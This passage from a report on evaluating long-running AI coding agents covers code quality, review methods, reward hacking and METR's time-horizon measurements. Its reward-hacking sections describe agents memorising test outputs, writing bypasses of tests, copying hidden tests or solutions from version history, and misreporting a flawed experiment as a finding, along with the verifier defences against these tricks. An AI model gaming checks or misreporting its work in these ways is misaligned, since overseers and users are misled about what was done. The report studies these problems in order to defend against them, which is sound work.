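| GPT-5.4 | 0.51 → 0.28 | 0.33 → 0.24 | 10.7% → 9.2% | 23.5% → 25.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49 → 0.21 | 0.32 → 0.21 | 14.8% → 9.2% | 28.1% → 24.0% |

The code became much cleaner by these measures, but the agents did not get better at extending it. If high erosion made the next change harder for an agent, the models with cleaner code should have passed more of the later steps. Part of the fall for GPT-5.5 may be luck, since the figures for the plain prompt come from each model's best run. The problems also have only three to eight steps, and messy code may do more harm over fifty. Messy code may be a bigger problem for a person who takes over the program than for an agent that can reread it all in seconds. Still, the experiment is a reason to measure how the next change goes directly, rather than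 infer it from erosion.

The last two columns also give some evidence of damage to earlier work. With the plain prompt, GPT-5.5 passed all the tests of new behaviour in 28.1% of the steps, but in nearly half of these it failed a test from an earlier step. Not all of those failures are new damage, because the agent may never have passed the old test. The tests cover only the program itself, so they would not detect an agent that deleted a colleague's files or, like the one in the shop, upgraded a library that another program needed.

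### Whether the user got what was wanted

The person who asked for the work is the best judge of whether it meets the need. Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work, where it knows what it would accept. An earlier Epoch AI article argued for this approach, saying that benchmarks with automatic scoring all have the same bottlenecks. In that first attempt, a researcher tried to hand several regular tasks to AI agents, and they failed every one.

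In October 2026, Epoch AI expanded the test to six models and 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Staff graded each result against a list of what they would expect from an employee (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the items on average.

Hong and colleagues count a score of 65% as a failed task, because someone still has to find and correct the faults. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models and set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about those models. An employee who did not check the set-up closely would have passed on a false result, even if the rest of the report was well written.

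*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) covers six newer models, none of which met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two nearly tie on the index that Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks.

A 17-point gap on so few tasks could come largely from two or three of them, and most of the tasks don't involve programming. Hong and colleagues found in October that models did better on clearly defined work such as coding than on work that requires judgement, so the gap between benchmark scores and usefulness may be smaller for code. But a long coding session also requires judgement, for example about what to build first or when to replace a design.

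The Remote Labor Index applies the same idea to freelance projects that professionals have already completed for pay, including web apps, architecture and animation. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that human evaluators compare the AI's result with the professional's and decide whether a paying client would accept it. Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8% of the projects, about twice as many as Claude Opus 4.8. The evaluators have to guess what the client would have thought, so this is weaker evidence than Epoch AI's, but it covers far more kinds of work.

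### Expert review and cheaper substitutes

Expert review comes closest to what users care about, but experts disagree. In METR's 2026 study, maintainers rejected about a third of the human patches that their own projects had once accepted. Some standards may have changed since then. The maintainers also rated the human patches about 90% of the way to ready on average, so much of the disagreement was probably over final details. Even so, a benchmark with only one reviewer per run would have very noisy scores.

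Review also takes more human time than any other method, and that time grows with the amount of code. At 500 lines an hour, one person would need more than 1,000 hours to read a program the size of Bun's original Zig code. In practice a reviewer would read selected parts, and an agent could do well by tidying those parts. If developers train models on reviewers' decisions, the models may also learn to write convincing descriptions of their changes, which is easier than getting every change right.

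A rubric splits the reviewer's judgement into separate items. METR's five kinds of problem from 2025 are a simple example, and Epoch AI's lists are more detailed. A rubric shows what is wrong with a piece of work and makes it easier to see where two reviewers disagree. It saves little money, because someone who knows the job has to write and apply it.

Scoring guides can also mislead in the same way as partial credit for subtasks. Hong and colleagues point out that models can earn points by suggesting promising research directions and still fail at the harder task of designing an experiment. An agent that knew the guide could collect the easy points first, for example by documenting every function in a program that doesn't work. Epoch AI avoids this by accepting a result only if it meets every item, but one badly written item can then cause good work to be rejected.

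An AI judge can apply a guide or its own general impression at a small fraction of the cost. On GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of professional tasks, the automated grader agrees with experts only about five percentage points less often than experts agree with one another, according to the Center for AI Safety. But an average can hide a consistent bias. Hong found that models preferred their own output to better work by people. A benchmark with such a judge would favour agents that used the same model or a closely related one.

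The Center for AI Safety also warns that AI judges have the same limits as the AI workers. A model that did not realise that the shop's owner meant domestic orders will probably miss the mistake when reviewing the patch. Agents may also be able to influence the judge with confident comments in the code or a summary that overstates their work. Yao and colleagues reduced these risks in their check of SWE-bench Pro by requiring a test to back up each objection. This works for wrong behaviour, but nobody can write such a test for a confusing design.

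A program can calculate static measures such as erosion and verbosity in moments, without a judge, and get the same answer every time. The comparison with human projects shows that agents' code is unusual, but not that a maintainer would reject it. Even the maintainers of the most popular projects have let a good deal of erosion build up.

They are also the easiest of these methods to game. In the example with seven functions, an agent could split the large function at an arbitrary point, dividing its 11 branches between two functions with complexities of about 6 and 7. Both are under the limit of 10, so the erosion would drop from 0.5 to zero, although the program would be no easier to understand and possibly harder. A measure like this is more useful for tracking an agent that has not been told about it than as a target.

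Static checks are easier to justify when they enforce a rule stated in the instruction. In Multi-step SWE's migration tasks, the agent has to remove outdated functions from the old framework, and the verifier searches the code for them. Zeng and colleagues limit their source code checks to explicit rules like this one.

### The case for tests alone

Given these difficulties, there is a good argument for scoring only what tests can check. Once written, tests cost very little to run on each new model, and two laboratories that run them on the same code should get the same result. Tests can also be neutral between coding styles. Zeng and colleagues designed theirs so that a correct solution is not penalized for its internal structure. Maintainers are not neutral in this way, since each project has its own conventions, and an agent that breaks one project's rules might satisfy another's.

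METR's 2025 study also raised the possibility that agents may need less of the documentation and tidy structure that human teams depend on, because they read faster than people and may remember more. If agents end up doing most of the maintenance, a benchmark that rewards those things would be measuring a human habit that no longer serves a purpose. METR thinks this somewhat unlikely, because good structure generally helps as projects grow. But in SlopCodeBench's experiment with prompts, cleaner code did not pass more tests, which fits the possibility better than it fits METR's doubt.

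The main weakness of the argument is that a test score doesn't capture enough of the differences between patches. A patch that is ready to use gets the same score as one that needs an hour of repairs, and the reversal between GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in METR's study suggests that some models' patches need more repair than others'. Some of the patches that maintainers rejected did not work, so style doesn't explain all the rejections.

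Tests can, however, measure ease of change more directly than any complexity score. A tester could give each agent's finished program to the same second agent, with the same new request, and record how often that agent succeeds and how many tokens it uses. The results would reflect good design without anyone having to define it. They would also depend on the choice of second agent, and a program that is easy for an agent to extend might still be hard for a person. This method would require at least one extra run for each program, which is far less effort than a full expert review of a large codebase.

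For the rest, maintainers could review a random sample of the runs that pass and estimate how many they would reject. A precise estimate for a single agent would require a fairly large sample. If maintainers reviewed 50 passing runs and rejected half, the true rejection rate could plausibly be between 36% and 64%. Fifty reviews would be enough to detect a problem as large as the one METR found, but not to distinguish two agents whose rates differed by ten percentage points.

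## Agents that pass without doing the work

Maintainers who review passing runs will sometimes find that an agent got a passing score without doing the intended work, which is a worse problem than untidy code. Researchers call this reward hacking. For example, an agent asked to write a compiler might hand in a program that recognises the test files and prints stored answers.

### Why long sessions leave more room for it

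An agent with hours to work can read every file in its container, examine the visible tests and try several shortcuts. Desai and colleagues found that some attempts to cheat on SWE-Marathon took 30 to 40 actions or more. Large projects also give the agent access to more of what the tests depend on, such as compilers, build settings and system libraries. And because a verifier has to run the agent's code to test it, that code can interfere with the scoring.

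On SWE-Marathon, attempts to cheat also used fewer tokens, between 5% and 45% of what honest runs used on the same task.

Still, session length is only part of the explanation. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 cheated over 43 times as often on the RE-Bench tasks as on the HCAST tasks. METR suggests that this was because o3 could see the whole scoring function in RE-Bench, although those tasks may also have been harder. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 4 to 18 hours for each of 26 engineering tasks and found attempts to cheat in only 1.3% of runs. Long sessions give agents the opportunity to cheat, but how often they do depends heavily on the model and on how much of the scoring it can access.

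### Four kinds of shortcut

Zeng and colleagues assumed that an agent's code might be hostile, so they designed the verifiers for Multi-step SWE to defend against four kinds of shortcut.

| Shortcut | What the agent does | Main defence |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering with the scoring | Alters the score, the tests or the program that runs them | Score a copy of the code where it cannot reach any of these |
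| Memorising expected outputs | Stores the answers to known tests instead of computing them | Test with inputs the agent has never seen |
| Handing the work to existing software | Wraps or copies a program that already does the job | Remove such programs, block downloads and scan for copies |
| Satisfying the check but not its purpose | Turns off a warning about outdated code and leaves the code in place | Observe the running program instead of trusting its settings |

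*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case of memorisation. An agent that was supposed to build a C compiler produced a 2,900-line table of stored outputs, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search program that managed the run chose the table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

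Using existing software is often good engineering, so the instruction has to specify what the agent may use. SWE-Marathon's compiler task, for example, lets the agent use gcc for the last stages of building a program but not for compiling C.

### How Multi-step SWE protects its verifiers

At the end of each step, the benchmark copies the agent's workspace into a separate container. The verifier there rebuilds the program from the agent's source code, so a doctored program file left in the workspace has no effect. It runs the new program under an unprivileged account that cannot read the expected outputs or change the score, and it shuts down the agent's processes before calculating the result. If the build fails or fewer tests run than expected, the step scores zero, so an agent gains nothing by stopping tests from running.

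Many official test suites are public, so an agent could store their answers. To prevent this, the verifiers for version upgrades add altered versions of the tests, such as Ethereum transactions with different account balances. For optimisation tasks, the verifier generates inputs at scoring time and uses separate ones to check correctness and speed. In 56 of the 69 tasks, the agent has no network access except to its own model, so it cannot download a finished implementation.

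Zeng and colleagues also attacked their own verifiers before release. Whenever an attack worked, they added a check and tested it on both the attack and the reference solution, to make sure it didn't reject honest work. In one attack on the cryptography library BoringSSL, an encryption function stored its outputs and returned them when it received the same inputs again. The verifier measured a 194-fold speedup, compared with 38-fold for the reference solution.

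Suppose, as a simplified example, that the original function takes 100 microseconds per call and looking up a stored answer takes half a microsecond. To get a reliable measurement, the verifier calls the function 1,000 times with the same input. The original takes 100,000 microseconds. The version with stored answers does the real work once and then 999 lookups, which takes about 600 microseconds, so it appears 167 times faster. If the input changes on every call, no stored answer matches, so this version does a wasted lookup and then the full work each time, making it slightly slower than the original. Zeng and colleagues fixed their verifier by changing the inputs on every timed call.

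Rejecting speedups above a set limit would not have been a safe alternative, because the fastest step that passed the correctness check in the evaluated runs achieved a 215-fold speedup, which was larger than the fake one.

### Attacking verifiers and checking the repairs

SWE-Marathon's maintainers also had agents attack its tasks, and they fixed 12 exploits before release. Many older benchmarks need the same testing and repair. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026), three models were told to try to pass 1,860 tasks from five command-line benchmarks without solving them. They succeeded on 409 tasks (22%) without seeing the verifiers' code. Because the models were told to cheat, the 22% doesn't measure how often agents cheat unprompted. Attackers with more information would probably find more weaknesses, and Cole and colleagues gave theirs the verifier's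 source code in some trials.

Repairs to benchmark tasks also need testing. Researchers at Scale AI repaired a SWE-bench Pro task whose container held protected material in the project's version history. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original method of reading this material no longer worked after the repair. But a copy of the hidden test remained elsewhere in the container, and the agent read it in one of seven new attempts. Replaying an old exploit shows only that one route is closed. Finding other routes takes new runs, which are expensive when each one lasts a day.

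### What SWE-Marathon's 13.8% means

Desai and colleagues looked for reward hacking in all 1,300 of their runs. A language model read each run's log, submitted files and verifier output, then gave the run a suspicion score from 0 to 1. They told the model to judge what the agent's code and commands did, regardless of what the agent claimed about them.

| What the audit found | Suspicion score | Runs |
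|---|---|---|
| At least one suspicious action, such as reading a solution file or drafting a way around the tests | 0.3 or more | 179 (13.8%) |
| A deliberate bypass in the submitted work | 0.85 or more | 132 (10.2%) |
| A deliberate bypass that earned a pass | 0.85 or more | 0 |

The 13.8% therefore includes agents that considered a shortcut and then dropped it. All 132 runs that submitted a bypass scored zero. The verifier fails any run that triggers one of the benchmark's anti-cheating checks, even if the other tests pass.

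The audit can only find cheating that leaves a trace, so Desai and colleagues treat these rates as lower bounds. The zero in the last row is also a lower bound, because a successful cheat that left no trace would look like an honest pass.

GPT-5.5 submitted a bypass in 26.0% of its runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 22.0% and Claude Opus 4.7 in 0.5%. Cutting off internet access would not have prevented these bypasses, because every attempt the audit found took place inside the container. One agent did a lot of legitimate work on the WebAssembly interpreter but then wrote a validity check that recognised the invalid programs in the visible tests. This bypass failed because the verifier rebuilt the test program from the specification at scoring time.

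OWE-Bench's 1.3% does not mean that agents now cheat a tenth as often, because the study used different criteria, newer models and different tasks. Cole and colleagues counted a run only if the agent's commands showed it pursuing the score without doing the intended work, and people checked every case. Eight of the 38 runs they counted had earned some credit. Setting those eight scores to zero lowered each model's average by at most 0.13 points and did not change the ranking.

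### Why hidden tests cannot measure cheating alone

Zhao and colleagues measure reward hacking as the gap between an agent's pass rates on visible and hidden tests, but most of this gap comes from poor engineering. One agent's database program passed every visible test, each covering a single feature, but only 35% of the hidden tests, which combined features. The agent had written separate code for each feature, and the parts did not work together. Among the runs with the largest gaps, the gap grows by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference solution, although size explains only about a fifth of the variation.

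In OWE-Bench, agents' work scored 18 points higher on average on the cases they had been given than on hidden ones. Agents attempted to cheat far too rarely to explain this gap. Measuring cheating requires reading what the agent did. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that a language model was very good at detecting clear cases of cheating, and that hidden tests improved detection only slightly.

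### How METR rescores suspect runs

METR runs an agent six times on each task to estimate its time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that staff flag suspicious runs using language models, keyword searches and their own reading. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide how to score them. A run counts as cheating if the agent exploited a bug in the environment or used a strategy the task did not allow, and METR normally scores such runs as failures.

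This decision determined the result for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested in the same harness, and calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
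| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

To see why the estimates differ so much, suppose an agent's six runs on a long task include one honest pass, two honest failures and three cheats. Its success rate is 17% if the cheats count as failures, 33% if METR discards them and 67% if they count as successes. The time horizon depends on where success falls below 50%, so a few such tasks can change it substantially. The effect is largest for the longest tasks, where there is little other data. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, only five of METR's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more. Discarding the cheating runs left no data for several informative long tasks. METR considers none of the three estimates robust.

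Counting runs where the agent cheated as failures is the best way to measure how often it delivers real work. This may underestimate what the agent could do, since it might have succeeded honestly in some of those runs. Discarding them is fair only if cheating is unrelated to difficulty. If an agent cheats mainly when it is stuck, discarding those runs would remove ones it would probably have failed and inflate its success rate.

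Closing the loophole and rerunning the task is better. Luo and colleagues did this with a task that required reconstructing a robot's description, which three models had passed by finding the answer online. After they blocked network access, only one of nine new attempts passed.

On a benchmark with partial credit, a score of zero may be worse than the score for submitting the starting material unchanged. PostTrainBench, which has agents train a model, instead gives a flagged run the score of the model before any training, so the agent loses its apparent gains but receives no further penalty.

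### Whether the agent or the benchmark failed

Luo and colleagues call any pass that does not reflect the intended ability "unearned". They call it a violation only if there is evidence that the agent used a specific method of cheating, did so knowingly, and affected or meant to affect its score. In one run, an agent wrote the seven tests it had been asked for, but put them in a new file instead of the existing one the marking guide required. The verifier should have caught this, but the agent had not cheated. Another agent passed after downloading the original version of the test file it was supposed to write and copying details from it. In that case the agent cheated and the benchmark failed to catch it.

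When SWE-Marathon's checks catch a bypass, the benchmark has worked and the agent has failed. In one such run, the agent acknowledged in its reasoning that it was not supposed to modify certain files, then treated the automated grading as a loophole.

Other cases are harder to judge. Programmers routinely read a project's version history, and an agent that finds the solution there may not have broken any stated rule. METR notes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often agents cheat. Two of the Scale AI researchers read the same logs from 39 runs and sorted the runs into legitimate passes, violations and other unearned passes. They disagreed on eight, and one was consistently harsher.

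An unearned pass is not evidence of ability, whoever is to blame for it. But who is to blame affects what should happen next. A maintainer has to repair the loophole, while a customer may want to avoid the agent.

### What a separate hacking rate would tell a user

Suppose agents E and F each do the job properly in 25 of 100 runs. E's other 75 runs fail openly, but F submits a bypass in 30 of its failures. A benchmark that detects every bypass gives both agents a solve rate of 25%, so the hacking rate is needed to tell them apart. At a company whose own tests miss those bypasses, F would appear to finish 55 jobs, but 30 of them would be fake.

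The violation rate also depends on the benchmark. On matched sets of SWE-bench Pro tasks that the models had passed, Luo and colleagues found violations in 73% of tasks for Claude Fable 5 and 11% for Claude Fable 5.1. For OpenAI's models, the share fell from 68% with GPT-5.6 Sol to zero with GPT-6 Astra. Most of the drop occurred because fewer agents took solutions from version history. Luo and colleagues do not attribute it to better behaviour, because access to that history and to the internet varied between sets of runs.

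A hacking rate is therefore useful only alongside a description of what the agent could access and what counted as cheating. Separating attempts, submitted bypasses and bypasses that earned credit, as Desai and colleagues do, would also help. Even under identical conditions, a lower rate in a newer model could mean that its cheating is harder to detect. METR writes that it might become more concerned if future models showed much less misbehaviour, because they may have learned to evade detection.

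## Human baselines and task length in human hours

A solve rate of 25% means something different on every benchmark, because some sets of tasks are much harder than others. METR's time horizon puts all tasks on one scale, the time a skilled person needs to complete them. Buyers can understand the unit, and in principle it keeps its meaning when METR replaces old tasks with longer ones. But someone has to do the tasks to find out how long they take.

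### From timed attempts to a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks. One of the easiest, identifying which of four files is a shell script, takes a person about three seconds. One of the harder ones, making a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster, takes about eight hours. Most of the tasks longer than a minute come from HCAST, a varied set of software tasks, and seven come from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems.

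METR starts by paying professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to do the tasks. They have about five years of experience on average, generally get the same instructions and tools as the agent, and work as fast as they can. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. If two people succeed, one in 4 hours and the other in 9, the length is √(4 × 9) = 6 hours. People's times often differ by a factor of two or more, and one very slow person raises a geometric mean less than an ordinary average.

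METR then runs the agent on every task, currently six times each, and marks each run as a success or a failure. Tasks scored on a scale need a pass mark, which METR bases on human performance. For HCAST, the pass mark is the target score that people had to reach. For RE-Bench, it is the average score that people reached in seven to nine hours.

The last stage is to fit a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task:

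P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the task's length in human time, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and β is how steeply success falls each time the length doubles. The values of h and β are the ones that best fit the agent's results. METR gives less weight to tasks from large families of similar tasks, so nine versions of the same problem count as much as three unrelated tasks.

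Suppose the fit gives an agent a 50% horizon of 16 hours and a slope of 0.7 per doubling. The predictions are:

| Task length in human time | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 94% |
| 4 hours | 80% |
| 8 hours | 67% |
| 16 hours | 50% |
| 32 hours | 33% |
| 64 hours | 20% |

The 80% horizon is the value of t at which P = 0.8. The odds of success are then 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.39. Dividing by the slope gives 1.39 / 0.7 ≈ 1.98 doublings, so the 80% horizon is 16 / 2^1.98, or about 4 hours. Kwa and colleagues found that real models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

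Someone who wants to leave an agent unsupervised might prefer a 99% horizon, which would be only about 10 minutes in this example. METR does not publish one, because measuring it would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could greatly change the result.

### What a 16-hour horizon means

The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can do, but people often mistake it for the time an agent can work alone. METR writes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent with a 16-hour horizon might need only an afternoon for a task that takes a person 16 hours. It might also run for three days on a harder task and produce nothing usable.

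Adding small jobs together does not make a long task either. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could divide them up. Its example of a long task is debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals a new problem. By this standard, much of the Bun port was not a long task, since the agents could translate different files at the same time.

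A 50% chance of success is an average across tasks of a given length, and the agent's chance on any one of them can be much higher or lower. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it solved about a third on every attempt, failed about a third on every attempt, and had mixed results on the rest. Running the agent again won't help a user whose task is one it always fails.

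*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría, who calculated for many models the task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding in all four runs. On average, this length was 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary horizon. If all tasks of the same length were equally hard for an agent, the slope in the example above would make it about five times shorter. Agents are thus more consistent than their success rates suggest, and much of the uncertainty is about which tasks they can do.

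METR measures the time horizon, in human hours, on tasks it describes as cleaner than most paid work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Kwa and colleagues rated the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks for 16 kinds of "messiness", such as surroundings that change while the agent works. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on both.

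### Whose hours count

METR usually times people who have never seen the code. Kwa and colleagues tested how much this matters using a small set of METR's internal pull requests. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers to fix the issues. The agents' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times but lower than the maintainers' times would have predicted.

If those ratios applied generally, the 16-hour agent in the example would have a horizon of only about one to three hours, measured by how long someone who knew the code would take. A company that wants to know whether an agent can take over a maintainer's work should use the lower range, while one that would otherwise hire a freelancer could use the 16 hours. The set was small, and the ratio is probably lower for long projects, because a newcomer would get to know the codebase over two months of work.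 Nobody has measured the ratio for sessions as long as the Bun port.

Failed attempts create a different problem. People succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts at the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, and METR leaves the failures out of the mean. In the example with times of 4 and 9 hours, suppose two more people gave up after 10 hours and would have needed 16 and 36 hours to finish. The geometric mean of the four completion times would be 12 hours, twice the length METR would record. Some failures are careless submissions rather than slow work, so the correction is not always this large. But leaving out people who would have taken longer makes tasks look shorter than they are, which lowers the horizon of every agent that can do them.

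Other tasks have no usable times. METR relied on researchers' estimates for 21 tasks in its original suite. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report that 29% of the 228 tasks in the current suite have lengths based on an expert's judgement, because METR could not get valid timings. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) adds that this happens more often with the long tasks. Cotra works at METR, so has no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem.

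The cause is mostly the amount of human time that baselines take. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 attempts and 2,529 hours of human work. When half of all attempts fail, METR needs about four attempts per task to get two usable times. At that rate, 30 tasks of 40 hours each could take 4,800 hours. A single 400-hour task, at the top of SWE-Marathon's range, could take 1,600 hours, and each person would need ten 40-hour weeks.

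### Running out of long tasks

Agents improved faster than METR could add long tasks. In January 2026, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, which expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. A month later, METR (2026) wrote in a progress report that it had to build much longer tasks to keep up.

METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February, was already hard to use. The estimated horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra did not take the 12 hours literally and described the benchmark as nearly saturated. The range extends much further above the estimate than below it. The suite has plenty of shorter tasks, and the agent's success on them rules out a low horizon. Ruling out a high one requires long tasks that the agent fails, and METR had few of those.

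On May 8, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current suite. A higher figure from that suite is best treated as a sign that its tasks are too easy to measure the agent accurately. The next month, cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol made measurement harder still, and METR could not settle on a robust estimate.

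More runs on the same tasks would do little to fix this. An agent that succeeds on a 20-hour task in all six runs will probably succeed in most of the next six too, and the suite may have no 100-hour task to test the agent on.

### What happens to the horizon when the human times are wrong

METR's standard calculation treats each task's human time as exact. In a LessWrong post from late November, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for errors in these times and recalculated both the horizons and their doubling time. The code is public, and AI wrote nearly all of it.

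| Change to the human times | Effect on models' horizons |
|---|---|
| Include the uncertainty in each task's time | Confidence intervals are 14% wider |
| Take failed human attempts into account | Horizons rise by 28 to 47% |
| Assume a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people | Horizons change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction |

In the third case, a 12-hour horizon could really be about 5 hours or 28 hours. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

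Errors in the human baselines that affect tasks of all lengths equally should change the estimated horizons but not the number of doublings between them. Suppose an older agent has a horizon of 2 hours and a newer one has a horizon of 8, two doublings later. If every task actually takes people twice as long as METR thinks, the true horizons are 4 and 16 hours, still two doublings apart. For similar reasons, Kwa and colleagues trusted their trend more than any single estimate. A suite that happens to contain easy tasks will raise every model's horizon.

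Errors that depend on task length are more serious. Kwa and colleagues found a probable example when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, using people's estimates of how long each fix would take. The horizon doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks for models from the same period. They suspect that the estimates, which assumed a maintainer who knew the code, were especially low for the easier tasks. That would make older models' horizons look too short and later improvement look too fast.

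ErnestScribbler has identified a similar bias that can't be tested with METR's public data. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, those tasks would look too short relative to the rest. METR would then underestimate the newest agents' horizons and overestimate the doubling time. This could matter more as METR adds longer tasks, because fewer people can do a month of specialised work and METR will have less choice about whom to hire.

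### What happens when the curve is wrong

Even with perfect human times, it would still be unclear how they relate to difficulty for an agent. To fit its curve, METR assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for agents by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption and analysed METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks. They estimated each task's difficulty from which models had solved it, then compared these estimates with the human times.

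For most task lengths, the relationship was close to METR's assumption. For tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes, however, difficulty barely changed with length. A model whose horizon rises from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon rises from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both increases are tenfold. This means fast growth on the chart can partly reflect the choice of tasks, though Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

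The relationship between difficulty and human time was roughly linear above 30 minutes, which is more encouraging for long sessions. But it could bend again at lengths the suite doesn't cover. Tasks that take people three months might be only a little harder for an agent than one-month tasks if the extra work is more of the same, or far harder if people spend the extra time changing designs that failed. Nguyen and Fithian suggest publishing a plot of difficulty against human time with any new set of horizons, so that readers can see such a bend.

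In a 2026 research note for METR, described by Nguyen and Fithian, Barry fitted one slope for all the models instead of a separate slope for each. The shared slope was better at predicting results left out of the fit. It probably helps most with the newest agents, because an agent with very few failures provides little information about how fast its success rate declines as tasks get longer. Nguyen and Fithian confirmed the improvement, and their own curves, which also share one shape across all models, predicted the results better still.

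The 80% horizon is more sensitive to such choices than the 50% horizon. Zhao cites an analysis by Moss that allowed tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty. In that analysis, the 80% horizon changes by about a factor of ten depending on whether it refers to a typical task of a given length or to the average over all tasks of that length. Few charts specify which they show, though a user with one particular project would want the figure for a typical task and a user with a large, mixed workload would want the average.

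Time horizons are hard to interpret in other fields too. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies METR's method to a public collection of mathematical programming problems. It concludes that the horizons are useful summaries but depend on the choice of human baseline, the type of task and the mix of attempts for each model. Horizons from different benchmarks therefore cannot be plotted on the same chart just because they are all in hours.

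### Whether agents get worse as a task goes on

Zhao reviews a debate over whether horizon curves show that an agent becomes more or less likely to fail the longer it works. In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord pointed out that METR's data matched a constant chance of failure for each minute of human work. Under that rule, an agent that succeeds on half of the one-hour tasks would succeed on a quarter of the two-hour tasks. Later analyses fitted more flexible curves, and Ord concluded in 2026 that the failure rate probably declines as a task goes on.

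Zhao proves that the curves cannot support this conclusion, because differences between tasks can produce the same pattern. Suppose half of all tasks suit an agent well and half suit it badly. Its chance of success halves with every extra 16 hours of task length in the first group and with every extra hour in the second, so the failure rate is constant within each group.

Averaged over both groups, the chance of success is 73% for one-hour tasks, so about 27% of runs fail in the first hour of work. It is 35.6% for eight-hour tasks and 34.0% for nine-hour tasks, so fewer than 5% of the runs that reach the ninth hour seem to fail during it. The failure rate falls because nearly all the long tasks the agent still completes are from the group that suits it, not because the agent becomes more reliable during a task.

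Repeated runs of the same task provide some of the missing information. If an agent nearly always gets the same result on a given task, then the tasks must differ greatly in how well they suit the agent. These differences flatten the overall curve of success against task length, so the failure rate within a task would have to rise as the task goes on to produce the curve that METR observes.

When Zhao applied this idea to METR's data, the results for five leading models on the original suite were evidence against a constant or falling failure rate. On the newer suite, the conclusion depended on how METR had obtained the human times. The method also needs several assumptions that the data cannot confirm, including that a one-hour task is like the first hour of a longer one. Human time may also be just a loose measure of difficulty, which would give the same result.

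Zhao therefore recommends experiments with the same task at several lengths. Benchmarks that use a chain of requests come closer to this than METR's suite because a tester can stop after any step. For now, a time horizon provides no evidence about whether an agent's work gets worse over a long session.

### METR's update of November 2026

On November 20, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published new measurements for METR with longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to the rest of the title, these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The results below come from press accounts of the update, which are partly based on other reporting.

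Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task leading models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, task length would grow tenfold in a year, compared with about 3.4 times at the 207-day doubling time that Kwa and colleagues calculated for 2019 to 2025.

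According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article, METR added tasks that it estimated would take people far longer than those in the original suite. The summary does not explain how METR made these estimates, but METR's update has an appendix on estimating difficulty and collecting human baselines.

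The 3.6-month doubling time depends heavily on how METR determined task lengths. A week-long horizon rests mainly on the longest tasks, and if METR estimated most of their lengths, the newest part of the trend has a weaker basis than the older part. Misjudging every task's length by the same factor would leave the doubling time unchanged, but misjudging only the new, longer tasks would change it. If estimators guessed 80 hours for work that takes 40, the newest models would look one doubling better than they are, which is 3.6 months of progress at the reported rate.

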